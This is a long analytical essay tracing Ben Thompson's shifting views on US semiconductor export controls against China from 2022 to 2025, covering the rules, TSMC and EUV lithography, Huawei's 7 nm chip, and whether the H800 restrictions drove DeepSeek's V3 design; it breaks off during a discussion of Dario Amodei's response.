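# Ben Thompson's changing view of US chip export controls on China, 2022–2025

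## What did the US controls restrict, and what had Thompson written before them?

Since 2018 the United States has increasingly restricted what Chinese companies can buy from the semiconductor industry. The first measures targeted individual companies. In October 2022 the government introduced two kinds of rules that applied to China as a whole. Chip controls limit sales of the most advanced finished chips, and equipment controls limit sales of the machines that make chips. The government justified the rules by citing the use of advanced chips in weapons design, military AI and surveillance.

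Ben Thompson, an American analyst, has written about these measures in his newsletter Stratechery from the start. He accepted the national controls, with misgivings, when they appeared. In February 2025, in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, he proposed that the US let China buy Nvidia's best chips and have its own chips made in Taiwan, but tighten the equipment controls.

Thompson, who has worked at Microsoft and at Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, started Stratechery in 2013 and has written it full-time since 2014. He publishes a free Article each week and three Updates for subscribers. According to his *About* page, his readers live in more than 85 countries and include technology executives and venture capitalists. Fortune's *Ben Thompson / Stratechery* cited an unofficial estimate of more than $3 million in revenue for 2020. In the February 2025 Article, he wrote that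 having lived in Taipei "off and on for over two decades" was one reason he was approaching the subject cautiously. He moved back to the United States later that year.

### Who makes chips, and with what

Most of the chip industry now splits design and manufacturing between separate companies. In the 1980s, a firm that wanted to sell chips generally needed its own factory, or fab. Morris Chang, then an executive at Texas Instruments, estimated that starting a chip company cost $50 million to $100 million, mostly because of manufacturing. In 1987 he founded TSMC in Taiwan as a pure foundry, a company that makes other firms' designs and sells none of its own. Thompson tells this story in *Chips and Geopolitics*, a Stratechery article from May 2020, and notes that Nvidia started in 1993 with only $20 million and has never owned a fab.

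Manufacturers name each generation of their technology, or process node, in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means denser chips. Smartphones, data centres and AI need the newest nodes, known as the leading edge. Cars and household appliances mostly use trailing-edge chips from older nodes, which still make up most of the industry's volume. TSMC serves both markets. In *Chips and China*, his October 2022 Stratechery article on that month's rules, Thompson points out that TSMC keeps old fabs running long after it has paid for them, including one it built in 1990.

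The hardest step in reaching a new node is lithography, the use of light to draw circuits on a silicon wafer. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, far wider than the features of a modern chip. A fab can compensate by exposing the same layer several times, but every extra pass adds cost and lowers the yield, the share of chips that work. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, which makes many of those extra passes unnecessary. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds EUV machines. Each has more than 100,000 parts and cost about $120 million at the time of Thompson's article. TSMC began using them for the critical layers of its chips in 2020, at the 5 nm node. China cannot buy EUV machines. Its leading foundry, SMIC, had still made 7 nm chips with DUV by 2022, though Thompson thought the yields were almost certainly poor.

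TSMC therefore matters to both governments. American companies such as Apple, AMD and Nvidia design leading-edge chips and depend on TSMC to make them, in fabs within easy reach of Chinese missiles. Chinese designers had come to depend on the same fabs. The China Project's *Editor's note for Tuesday, June 9, 2020* (2020) quotes analysts' estimates that the United States accounted for about 60% of TSMC's revenue and China for 20%. TSMC in turn relies on American technology, which lets the US government legally restrict which customers TSMC supplies.

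A large AI model is too big to train on a single chip, so developers divide the work among thousands. After each chip computes its share, the chips have to exchange results before the next step can begin. If the links between them are slow, fast processors sit idle. Interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which chips pass data to one another, therefore matters for training almost as much as raw speed, which is why a regulator might cap it.

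### The rules from 2018 to January 2025

The measure against ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, was a punishment for breaking sanctions. ZTE had shipped equipment to Iran and North Korea, and in March 2017 it agreed to pay $1.19 billion and accepted a suspended seven-year loss of export privileges. In April 2018 officials found that it had lied to them about disciplining the staff responsible, some of whom had received full bonuses. The U.S. Department of Commerce then imposed the suspended penalty, which it announced in *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018). The order barred ZTE from any transaction in goods subject to US export rules, including goods other than chips, and would have run until March 2025, according to Covington's *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018). The department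 withdrew it three months later, in July, after ZTE paid a $1 billion penalty and put another $400 million in escrow, according to *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche of $1.4 Billion* (2018). Thompson later counted the ZTE order as the first version of what he calls the "chip ban", although it had little in common with the later rules except its effect on a Chinese buyer.

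The government turned to Huawei next, and in May 2019 it forbade American firms to sell to the company without permission. Huawei could still design its own chips and have them made abroad, and on 15 May 2020 the Commerce Department moved to stop this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained at the time in its newsletter *Worth Knowing* that the new rule covered foreign foundries that made Huawei's designs with American equipment. TSMC reportedly stopped taking new orders from Huawei. A second amendment in August extended the rule to chips that other companies had designed. At the end of 2020 the government also blacklisted SMIC, but the restriction covered only tools "uniquely required" for nodes of 10 nm and below. Many machines can work at several nodes, so exporters concluded they could keep selling them.

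The rules of 7 October 2022 applied to all of China. The chip controls are in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export rules. A chip needed a licence for China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power. The score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip performing 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores exactly 4,800. The rule did not cover an equally powerful chip with slower links, and Nvidia designed the H800, a version of its H100 with reduced interconnect bandwidth, to take advantage of this.

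BIS would deny most licence applications by default. The rule also covered chips made abroad with American technology, so a Chinese company could not avoid it by ordering a restricted chip from TSMC. Huawei remained shut out of TSMC, and BIS imposed similar limits on 28 other Chinese organisations, many of them involved in supercomputing. Other Chinese customers could still order leading-edge chips from TSMC if the chips fell below the rule's thresholds, such as phone processors.

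For equipment, BIS combined a list of specified machines with a test of where any item was going. A seller needed a licence for anything subject to US export rules if it knew that the item was bound for a Chinese fab working beyond certain thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives them as follows:

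- logic chips with non-planar transistors (the three-dimensional kind that modern processors use) at 16 or 14 nm and below
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nm half-pitch or less
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more

License applications for Chinese-owned fabs faced a presumption of denial, while BIS would judge applications for fabs owned by multinational companies case by case. The controls left trailing-edge production largely unrestricted.

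The third part of the package required American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China. "Support" included shipping or servicing goods that were not otherwise subject to American rules, so the clause covered an American engineer maintaining a foreign machine in a restricted Chinese fab. Earlier law had generally applied only if the person knew that the work served a forbidden military end. BIS argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made this hard to know, so it required a licence even when the person could not tell what the chips were for. The equipment controls took effect on 7 October, the clause on US persons on 12 October and the chip controls on 21 October.

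On 17 October 2023 BIS removed the interconnect test, so a score of 4,800 was enough to bring a data-centre chip under control, whatever the speed of its links. The H800 could no longer go to China without a licence. BIS also added a second measure, performance density, which divided processing power by the area of the chip. It covered smaller chips that buyers might otherwise have combined to reach the same total. BIS extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries and to the foreign branches of companies headquartered in China, and it added more equipment to the controls, including some DUV machines. Nvidia later designed the H20 to comply with these limits.

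The package of 2 December 2024 dealt mainly with manufacturing. It restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies AI processors with data, along with 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software. BIS also added 140 organisations to its Entity List, which names foreign parties that exporters need a licence to supply. Most belonged to China's chip industry.

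In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which required a licence to export advanced AI chips to almost anywhere in the world. Eighteen close allies received broad exemptions, most other countries faced caps on the computing power they could import, and China remained shut out. The rule also controlled, for the first time, the weights of the most capable closed AI models (the learned numbers that make up a model). The rule would have affected China mainly by limiting its access to chips through third countries. It never took full effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

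### What Thompson had argued by early 2022

Thompson first made a prediction about these policies at the time of the ZTE order. His *ZTE* index lists an Update on the order dated 17 April 2018, and in February 2025 he quoted what he had written then. He expected "a separation at the hardware layer" in the long run. He argued that Chinese manufacturers had concentrated on high-volume, lower-precision parts because they could buy the difficult components from the United States, Taiwan and Japan. If Washington could stop those sales at will, China could no longer safely rely on imports and would have a reason to make the components itself. He expected China to commit more strongly to this if the order hurt ZTE as badly as seemed likely.

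This is hard to score as a forecast. Thompson himself said that China was already investing heavily in chips, so the spending that followed cannot all be attributed to the ZTE order, and the company got its reprieve within three months. A year later, Stratechery's *China, Leverage, and Values* (May 2019) gave a better account of the episode, arguing that the order mattered because it had exposed the "extreme vulnerability" of China's technology giants to American action. That lesson still applied after the order was lifted.

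The 2019 Article also shows that Thompson did not oppose pressure on China. He thought the United States then had "the most leverage it ever will have", since China would spend whatever it took to catch up but would need many years. He rejected the idea that Washington had started a technological cold war, because China had been shutting out American internet companies for a decade. The Chinese state's use of technology also troubled him, and he called the use of surveillance to turn a city into a prison "terrifying". So although he believed restrictions would spur Chinese investment, in 2019 this was a drawback to weigh against his considerable sympathy for the policy.

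The Huawei rule of May 2020 gave Thompson a different worry. In an Update on Huawei that he has quoted repeatedly since, he wrote that if the United States and China ever went to war, it would probably be over Taiwan. Both countries needed TSMC, and a war would probably destroy at least part of it, so each had a reason to keep the peace. Cutting China off from TSMC would weaken China's reason, and Thompson listed this as "one of the risks" of the policy.

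This argument assumes that Beijing would expect to lose TSMC in a war, but some Chinese writers imagined capturing it. ChinaTalk's *Huawei Banned, So Let's Invade Taiwan to Take TSMC?*, a survey of reactions on the Chinese platform WeChat, found a "disconcerting number" of articles suggesting that control of Taiwan would solve Huawei's problems. Thompson feared that a cut-off would leave China with less to lose from a war. These articles suggest that it could also give China more to gain, though online commentary is poor evidence of what China's leaders intend. That gain is plausible only if China could take the fabs intact and keep them running without foreign suppliers, which is doubtful because TSMC depends heavily on Western equipment.

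In *Chips and Geopolitics*, written the same month in 2020, Thompson welcomed TSMC's plan for a $12 billion fab in Arizona, though the fab would be small. He read the plan as a sign that Taiwan could no longer stay between the United States and China and sell to both. He did not conclude that the United States should keep TSMC open to China. He wrote that American military planners had to prepare for a war they hoped would never come.

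He brought these ideas together in *Tech and War*, which Stratechery published in March 2022, eleven days after Russia invaded Ukraine. Thompson considered whether Washington should ease its restrictions on SMIC in exchange for Chinese support against Russia. In the short term, such a deal might end the war sooner. In the medium term, access to Western technology would help China build better products, which its military could use. In the long term, if China were cut off, it would develop an alternative to Western technology beyond the reach of sanctions, and would lose its incentive to leave Taiwan alone. The short- and long-term effects thus favoured selling to China, despite the medium-term military risk.

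Thompson wrote that there was "no obvious answer", and his reasoning could not have produced one, because he did not date the three periods or say how much each should count. If China needed twenty years to replace TSMC and ASML, the medium term would cover most of what a government can plan for, and refusal would look sensible. If China could replace them within five years, the same reasoning would count against the controls. The short-term benefit also depended on one possible bargain over Ukraine, and would disappear if China had no interest in it. Thompson thought the world might drift by default into a complete separation of trade and technology, as in the Cold War, but he hoped that American technology would remain attractive enough, and hard enough to replace, to keep the two sides dependent on each other.

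## Why did Thompson accept the controls in 2022 and 2023, and what did he fear?

Thompson at first approved of the October 2022 rules. He responded to them in a subscriber-only Update, of which only a quotation in The Bulwark, an American political site, and a one-line summary from Stratechery are public. He credited Trump with upsetting the conventional wisdom on China and thought the Biden administration was "correct to pursue those previous actions to their logical conclusion". He also took the rules as confirmation that both parties now saw China as an adversary, and he advised technology companies with investments there to diversify.

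Thompson thought the equipment controls made this ban different. He had argued since 2018 that refusing to sell components to China would push it to make its own. The new rules gave it more reason to do so, but they also denied it the tools it would need and the American engineers who serviced the tools it already had. Thompson compared China to someone who wants strong legs but has to "first figure out how to make weights", with the weights standing for chipmaking equipment, the most complex tools ever invented.

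Earlier limits on equipment had been far looser. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), whom Thompson interviewed in December 2022 and twice in 2023, described the 2020 restrictions on SMIC in CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. Few tools met their "uniquely required" test, because a fab can sometimes reuse more than 90% of its equipment from one node to the next. Between November 2020 and April 2021 the Commerce Department approved 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, for SMIC's suppliers. Thompson therefore had good reason to see the 2022 rules, which covered any advanced fab in China, as a real change.

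Thompson approved of the controls but warned of their risks. The Update's summary in *Chips*, an index of his Stratechery posts, describes a policy that "makes logical sense, even as it makes the status quo more fragile". A second Update, which *YMTC* dates to 17 October, covered the AI motive behind the rules and how China might interpret them differently. He discussed the same problem the next day on his podcast, Sharp Tech. The description of that episode, *Questions, Concerns and Unknowns after the China Chip Ban* (2022), contrasts the narrow American purpose with the "broad attack" that Beijing would probably perceive, and adds that heightened American attention to Taiwan could itself be dangerous.

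The text of the rule partly supports the broad reading. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited weapons and surveillance, but it also wrote that China's ability to produce advanced chips domestically would itself be against American interests. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the target was their whole advanced chip industry.

### Three time frames in *Chips and China*

Thompson explained his reasoning to all readers in late October, in Stratechery's *Chips and China*. Near the end he asks, "So is this chip ban the right move?", and considers the medium, long and short term in turn.

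Thompson expected the controls to have significant effects on Chinese AI in the medium term, which the administration had named as a target. AI needs large numbers of fast processors, and he thought AI would matter to the military and to innovation in general, perhaps including the design of better chips. If so, a country ahead in chips could use its lead to get further ahead.

In the long term, he feared that the United States had given up "a permanent economic advantage". As long as Chinese companies could buy what they needed, they had no commercial reason to compete with TSMC or ASML, because catching up would cost too much. The controls gave them one, and he could imagine them one day undercutting American chip companies as they had undercut manufacturers of labour-intensive goods. He also feared that China's AI might catch up and even move ahead, because the Chinese government was more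 willing to use technology intrusively.

Thompson did not think this would happen soon, because China would have to reproduce TSMC, the companies that equip it, and the companies that supply those. ASML has more than 800 suppliers for its EUV machines, including Zeiss for the mirrors and TRUMPF for the laser. He cited Intel as evidence that money alone would not be enough. In 2012 Intel invested more in ASML than any other chipmaker did, paying $3.1 billion for a 15% stake and $1 billion for research. It then chose to keep its older machines, exposing a wafer up to four times, and failed for years to ship its 10 nm chips. TSMC had worked closely with ASML through earlier changes of technology, and in Apple it had a customer willing to pay for the fastest chips. Thompson thought that China, cut off from such partners, would in some respects have to be like Intel, "doing too much on its own".

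He then listed three advantages on China's side. First, China knew that EUV machines could be made, which ASML had not known when it began. Second, it had benefited from years of shared technology. SMIC had produced 7 nm chips on ASML's machines, and Thompson said that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's counterpart to ASML, had built immersion machines. (Immersion, the most advanced form of DUV, fills the space between lens and wafer with liquid to sharpen the image.) Third, China had "unlimited money and infinite motivation". Money could not replace experience, but it could pay for a process that ruined many of its chips, and that waste would not matter much for military chips. The ban would also make Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu demanding customers for Chinese foundries, as Apple had been for TSMC.

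The word "permanent" is too strong, however. CSIS dates China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips to 2014 and 2015, before any of the American measures. It says the drive became a top national security priority after the ZTE order of 2018, with more than $100 billion in state support. China was already trying to end the American advantage before the October rules, though the rules may have hastened its loss.

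Thompson worried most about the short term. In *Tech and War*, seven months earlier, he had feared for Taiwan's safety once China developed its own technology and no longer needed TSMC. Now, as he saw it, the United States had cut China off from TSMC before China had a replacement, and he asked what use TSMC would be to China if it could not buy the chips. He overstated the cutoff. Most Chinese companies could still order chips below the rule's thresholds from TSMC, so China still had a stake in the company, though a smaller one.

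Thompson also raised a danger he had not raised in 2020, which was China's growing share of trailing-edge chips. He estimated that its share of chips at nodes above 45 nm had risen from 23% in 2019 to more than 35%, and its share between 28 and 45 nm from 19% to almost 30%. The American shares in 2019 were 9% and 6%. Intel was only three to five years behind TSMC in advanced chips, so the United States could eventually replace those it would lose in a war. Basic chips would be much harder to replace, because Intel had always sold or reused its old equipment and had almost no trailing-edge fabs. The more of these chips China made for itself, the more it would gain, relative to the United States, if TSMC were destroyed.

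The administration had reasons to exempt trailing-edge chips, since American consumer products depended on them and most equipment makers earned about a third of their revenue in China. But the exemption directed Chinese investment towards the part of the industry where Thompson thought the United States was most vulnerable. He returned to the subject in December 2022 with an Update about China "doubling down" on trailing-edge capacity, in the words of its summary.

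Under this argument, China could gain something from attacking TSMC, but that doesn't mean the gain would outweigh the harm. Thompson recognised this and was still "on balance, skeptical about a conflict" because war would ruin both economies, although the rules had raised his concern "significantly".

Thompson never answered his own question with a yes or a no. He ended the Article with the hope that the two countries will "go no further than squabbles". He did not withdraw the approval he had given in the Update, but his reasons there were different: he thought the rules followed from earlier policy and would be hard for China to overcome. He did not say in either text how much extra risk of war a lead in AI would justify, and without that the three time frames cannot settle the question. He kept looking for other views, publishing an interview about the ban with Dan Wang, an analyst of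 Chinese technology, on 27 October, and later the three interviews with Allen.

### The Huawei phone

On 29 August 2023, while the American commerce secretary was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro. James reported in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that TechInsights, a company that takes electronics apart to analyse them, had found a processor in the phone that SMIC made with its second-generation 7 nm process. Chinese state media declared that American sanctions had failed, and many in Washington were alarmed.

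Thompson disagreed with both reactions. *SMIC*, his index of posts on the company, summarises an Update of 11 September arguing that the phone "shouldn't be a surprise" and that the United States should not overreact. TSMC had already made 7 nm chips using only DUV machines, and China owned plenty of those machines. SMIC had also produced a simpler 7 nm chip by 2022, which Thompson covered in an Update that August, two months before the rules. CSIS supports him. The earlier chip was a cryptocurrency-mining chip without the dense memory that makes a phone processor harder to manufacture, and SMIC had been working on the improved process since at least early 2020.

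He also denied that the phone showed the controls had failed. He argued that SMIC was "almost certainly" not making the chip economically and that DUV would not take the company much further. In an Update passage that appears in ChinaTalk's *Huawei's Breakthrough* (2023), he wrote that China could pass the 5 nm barrier only by going back to decades-old technology and learning to build its own lithography machines. SMEE was working with 248 nm light, a technology from around the turn of the century. It still had to master 193 nm light, then immersion, then EUV, which might take 15 years. He called the phone a "short-term propaganda victory" that could distract Chinese leaders from that work.

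This account of SMEE conflicts with *Chips and China*, where Thompson said the company had its own immersion machines. If the later account is correct, China started with a smaller advantage than he said in 2022.

The day after the Update, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, saying in their subtitle that the sanctions had failed. They had heard from sources in China that SMIC's process produced about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, roughly twice as many as TSMC's 5 nm and 6 nm processes. That would make the yield respectable, though they admitted that their evidence was not conclusive. They also thought SMIC could reach 5 nm with DUV at a tolerable cost. They estimated that doing without EUV would raise the cost of lithography by 55 to 60%. Because lithography is only about 30% of the cost of processing a wafer, the total would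 rise by 17 or 18%, which they round to 20%, before counting extra defective chips. James agreed that DUV could reach 5 nm, and potentially 3 nm, but at a lower yield and higher cost, which the Chinese state might choose to ignore.

Thompson's point about economics is weakened by his own statement a year earlier that poor yields would not stop China from making chips for its military. High costs would make it hard for SMIC to win customers from TSMC, but SMIC could still supply state-backed buyers. Huawei's plans also suggested more than token production. According to CSIS, the company expected to sell about 40 million phones in 2023, roughly half of them with the new chip.

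Allen wrote that the administration had meant to push Chinese chipmaking back to a level before 14 nm by cutting off parts, updates and maintenance, but SMIC had advanced instead. By that standard, the equipment controls had failed. But he argued that a policy can fall short of some goals without being useless. Industry experts told him that Chinese toolmakers together could not supply even 10% of the types of advanced equipment used in a 7 nm fab. This dependence on foreign tools is better evidence for Thompson's conclusion than Thompson's own guess about SMIC's costs.

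### EUV and the bet on 2030

On 18 October 2023, the day after the Biden administration tightened the rules, Thompson published his fullest defence of the policy, *China Chips and Moore's Law*, on Stratechery. He said the problem had been "drawing the line at 10 nm", because machines that can make 10 nm chips can also make 7 nm ones.

In the October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the threshold for logic chips at 16 or 14 nm, not 10 nm. The 10 nm figure appears in the notice that blacklisted SMIC (Federal Register, 2020), and Thompson may have confused the two. The mistake makes the 2022 controls look narrower than they were and SMIC's success less damaging to them, because a 7 nm chip was well inside the range that BIS meant to block. Thompson's broader point that most equipment works at several nodes still applies at the 16 or 14 nm threshold. Patel and colleagues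 wrote that SMIC was buying tools for 28 nm production, which the rules allowed, and using them at 7 nm.

For Thompson the line that mattered was 5 nm, where TSMC first needed EUV. He began from Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, most recently about every three years. From it he derived what he called "Moore's Precept", the expectation that computing will keep getting both faster and cheaper. He tested this against figures for TSMC's successive nodes, which he described as approximate for the older ones:

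| TSMC process | Introduced | Million transistors per mm² | Price per wafer | Price per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | 2019 | 91.2 | $9,346 | $1.45 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 138.2 | $16,988 | $1.74 |
| 3 nm (N3E) | 2023 | 215.6 | $20,000 | $1.31 |

The price per transistor rose by 20% at 5 nm, mainly because EUV machines were expensive, and the precept seemed to have failed. At 3 nm the price fell below its 7 nm level. Thompson concluded that EUV now more than paid for itself, and that a country without it would miss future gains.

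The two measures support him to different degrees. N3E fits 2.4 times as many transistors into the same area as 7 nm, but each transistor costs only 10% less. A chip with 10 billion transistors would shrink from about 110 to 46 square millimetres, and its cost would fall from $14.50 to $13.10. China's real cost disadvantage was probably larger, since these are TSMC's prices and SMIC's yields were worse. Still, China's main disadvantage in 2023 was in density, which brings speed and lower power use. A buyer can partly make up for that by using more chips and electricity.

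Most of the controls' value therefore depends on the gap widening. Thompson wrote that the idea makes sense only if Moore's Law continues, so that the chips of five or ten years later are far better than those of 2023. If TSMC kept doubling density every three years while SMIC stayed at 7 nm, the ratio between their densities would rise from 2.4 to about 12 by 2030. If progress stopped at 3 nm, the ratio would stay at 2.4, and the controls would have put China at a moderate, fixed disadvantage while giving it a strong incentive to become independent. The ratio also depends on whether EUV is necessary at 5 nm. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to reach that node by 2025 or 2026 with about 130 million transistors per square millimetre, which would cut N3E's density advantage to a ratio of 1.7 and the projected 2030 ratio to about 8.

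Thompson called the H800 loophole "a real one" because denying China EUV machines would achieve less if it could still buy chips made with them. TSMC made the H800 with EUV, on an improved version of its 5 nm process. Nvidia had reduced the speed of the chip's links from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, which Thompson thought made AI development in China slower and more costly but didn't stop it. He considered the loophole serious because AI was the military use of chips that should concern the United States most, while many other weapons run well on old chips. Patel and colleagues thought the speed limit barely mattered. They wrote that most methods of dividing up training work could manage with the slower links, and that each chip in the largest H100 clusters had only 50 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with chips in other servers.

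Thompson asked readers to judge the policy by "the capabilities of 2030 and beyond", not by a smartphone in 2023. A test that distant makes it easy to dismiss early bad news, but his argument implies some earlier signs of trouble: SMIC producing 5 nm chips in volume without EUV, density improving more slowly at TSMC, or Chinese developers continuing to obtain chips made with EUV.

He still saw good arguments against having controls at all. China had every incentive to build replacements, might gain leverage through trailing-edge chips, and could be undercutting America's best companies in 20 years. But "that die", he wrote, "has long since been cast", and he concentrated on how the controls could succeed. The Article does not mention the danger to Taiwan, which had been his greatest worry a year earlier.

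## What did DeepSeek change in his argument?

Thompson was uneasy about the controls before DeepSeek became famous, mainly because of how far they were spreading. On 12 December 2024, ten days after the Biden administration's last package of chipmaking controls, he published another interview with Gregory Allen. Thompson's index of posts on SMIC describes it as covering what had gone wrong with earlier rules and why the United States "needs to accept it already declared silicon war". That phrase fits Allen's remark, quoted by ICLE, an American law and economics think tank, that the new rules could reach chipmaking equipment from "any company on Earth". In the discussion introduced by Welch and Schneider (2024) in *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, Allen and Dylan Patel were unimpressed by the package, partly because Chinese stockpiling might already have made some of it obsolete.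 On this view, half-measures give China a reason to build its own chip industry while leaving it able to do so.

The summary of Thompson's 14 January 2025 Update on the AI diffusion rule reads, "the motivation makes sense, but the precedent and second-order effects are worrisome". Two weeks later he complained that the administration had turned chip sales into a "permission-based structure", which suggests that the precedent that worried him was the rule's nearly worldwide licence requirement.

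DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its V3 model around Christmas. In the week of Donald Trump's inauguration it released R1, which reasons through a problem before answering and performed nearly as well as o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. The same day, Thompson published an interview with himself on Stratechery, titled *DeepSeek FAQ*.

Thompson began by admitting that he had covered R1 the previous Tuesday but had "totally failed to anticipate" how the news would affect the debate about the United States and China. He had made the same mistake in 2023, when he expected the 7 nm chip in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro but not Washington's "overwrought reaction". He now blamed that reaction, and officials' poor understanding of chip production, for the expansion of controls that culminated in the diffusion rule.

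This history is hard to reconcile with what he wrote at the time. In *China Chips and Moore's Law*, published on Stratechery in October 2023, he named Nvidia's H800 and A800 (a weakened A100) as the new rule's primary target. Officials had reason to restrict those chips whether or not Huawei launched a phone, and Thompson defended the policy. By 2025 he was calling the process an overreaction, although he had supported its first step.

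### The argument of *DeepSeek FAQ*

Thompson thought DeepSeek had probably trained V3 on legal chips. The company reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it had used 2,048 H800s for 2.788 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Many people thought the number was impossibly low, so Thompson checked it. Training covered 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. He calculated that each token required about 333 billion operations, and that the cluster could perform at most 3.97 billion billion operations a second. At that speed, training would take about 0.7 million chip-hours. Real clusters run well below their peak, so DeepSeek's total, about four times as high, is believable.

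Thompson wrote that the chip ban prohibited H100s "but not H800s", but the ban had covered H800s since October 2023. DeepSeek's H800 purchases were legal only if it had made them before then.

Thompson's central claim was that V3 was so cheap because DeepSeek had designed it around the limits of Nvidia's H800 chip. The company's design decisions, he wrote, "only make sense if you are constrained to the H800". He thought that with H100s, DeepSeek would probably have built a larger cluster and spent less effort on optimisation. American labs had taken that easier route, in his view, because Nvidia kept selling them better systems. He concluded that earlier versions of the ban "seem to have directly led to DeepSeek's innovations".

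He added that the same methods would help Huawei's Ascend chips. If so, the controls had indirectly made China's own chips more useful. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (June 2025) gives him some support. It describes how DeepSeek runs its models on H800s and treats those techniques as "valuable references" for running them on Huawei's system. This evidence is about running finished models, though, and training one on Ascend chips is a separate problem.

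Thompson then objected to the thinking behind the policy, writing that the United States was competing through "the denial of innovation in the past" when it should be innovating. He argued that denial might help for a while but would create competitors in chips and chipmaking equipment, where America was dominant. He had made the same long-term argument in 2022, then set it aside in 2023 because the decision had already been made. Now he returned to it and tied it to a wider complaint about regulation, attacking Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which he thought protected established companies such as OpenAI from competitors. He ended by saying the country could either expand the controls, "for very logical reasons", or concentrate on competing.

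The article also makes the case for the controls. Thompson wrote that the easiest argument to make was that the chip ban mattered more than ever, because America's lead in software was disappearing. Knowledge crosses borders freely, but a government can stop a physical product, and he called the United States "justified" in withholding chips from China. Calling the argument easy to make may not be a full endorsement, but he did not reject it. He also granted that DeepSeek "would be even more effective with more computing", and he did not call for an end to the controls.

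### Which methods did the H800 make necessary?

Each of DeepSeek's servers holds eight chips. Chips in the same server exchange data through Nvidia's NVLink, and a slower network called InfiniBand connects the servers. DeepSeek's engineers write in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) that Nvidia cut the H800's NVLink speed "for regulatory compliance". The cut left 400 gigabytes per second, counting traffic in both directions. In one direction, DeepSeek could achieve about 160 gigabytes per second inside a server and 40 between servers.

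Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because the H800's slower NVLink made it inefficient. Developers often use this method to split a single calculation among several chips, which must constantly exchange partial results.

Thompson's own example was that DeepSeek assigned 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to communication, mostly to passing data between NVLink and InfiniBand. It used this 15% of each chip's units to keep the rest supplied with data. DeepSeek also limited each token to four servers to reduce the data crossing the slow network, and wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe that lets chips compute and communicate at the same time. Without this overlap, communication would have taken about as long as computing.

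These methods compensate for slow links between chips, but the regulation only partly explains why the links were slow. The slowest links, those between servers, had a nominal speed of 50 gigabytes per second for each chip. Patel and colleagues had reported the same speed for the largest H100 clusters in 2023. A company with unrestricted chips would have met the same bottleneck if it spread a model like V3 across many servers. DeepSeek also wrote that DualPipe is more efficient even when the chips have little data to exchange.

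The largest savings have even less to do with the H800. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many specialised parts, only a few of which process any given token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training it took 250 billion operations per token, which is lower than Thompson's estimate and about a tenth of the 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. DeepSeek also compressed the data that the model keeps in memory about the text it has already processed, to 70 kilobytes per token compared with 516 for Llama. It had used both methods in V3's predecessor, V2, and both save money on any chip. So does training with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones and can in theory double the speed of the main calculations.

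A mixture of experts also makes slow links between chips a bigger problem, because each token has to travel to whichever chips hold its experts. Zhao and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek's InfiniBand network would limit V3 to about 67 tokens per second for each user. On a newer Nvidia system with much faster links, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200. A team concerned only with slow links would hardly have chosen this design. DeepSeek seems to have chosen it to save computation, and then had to solve the resulting communication problem.

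Thompson's claim that *all* of DeepSeek's decisions depended on the H800 is therefore wrong. Elsewhere in the Article he wrote more cautiously of "a huge number" of innovations, but even that probably overstates the effect of the controls. He may have overstated it partly because he confused two terms. He wrote that the H800 lacked memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, but it actually lacked interconnect bandwidth, as he had correctly written in 2023. That mistake would make DeepSeek's memory compression look like a response to American rules.

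Thompson has better evidence for his guess that DeepSeek would have built a larger cluster without the controls. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could connect 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over 2,000. The controls therefore limited DeepSeek's choices, but this is clearer evidence that they held the company back than that they made it inventive.

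### Was DeepSeek short of chips?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, rejected the causal claim that same week. He competes with DeepSeek and had called for stronger controls a few weeks earlier. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he argued that V3's low cost was normal. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars, so an equally good model should by then cost a third or a quarter as much. He also judged V3 weaker than Sonnet, which he thought accounted for about another factor of two in training cost. A cost roughly one-eighth of Sonnet's would therefore be "on trend", and he thought V3 did no better than that.

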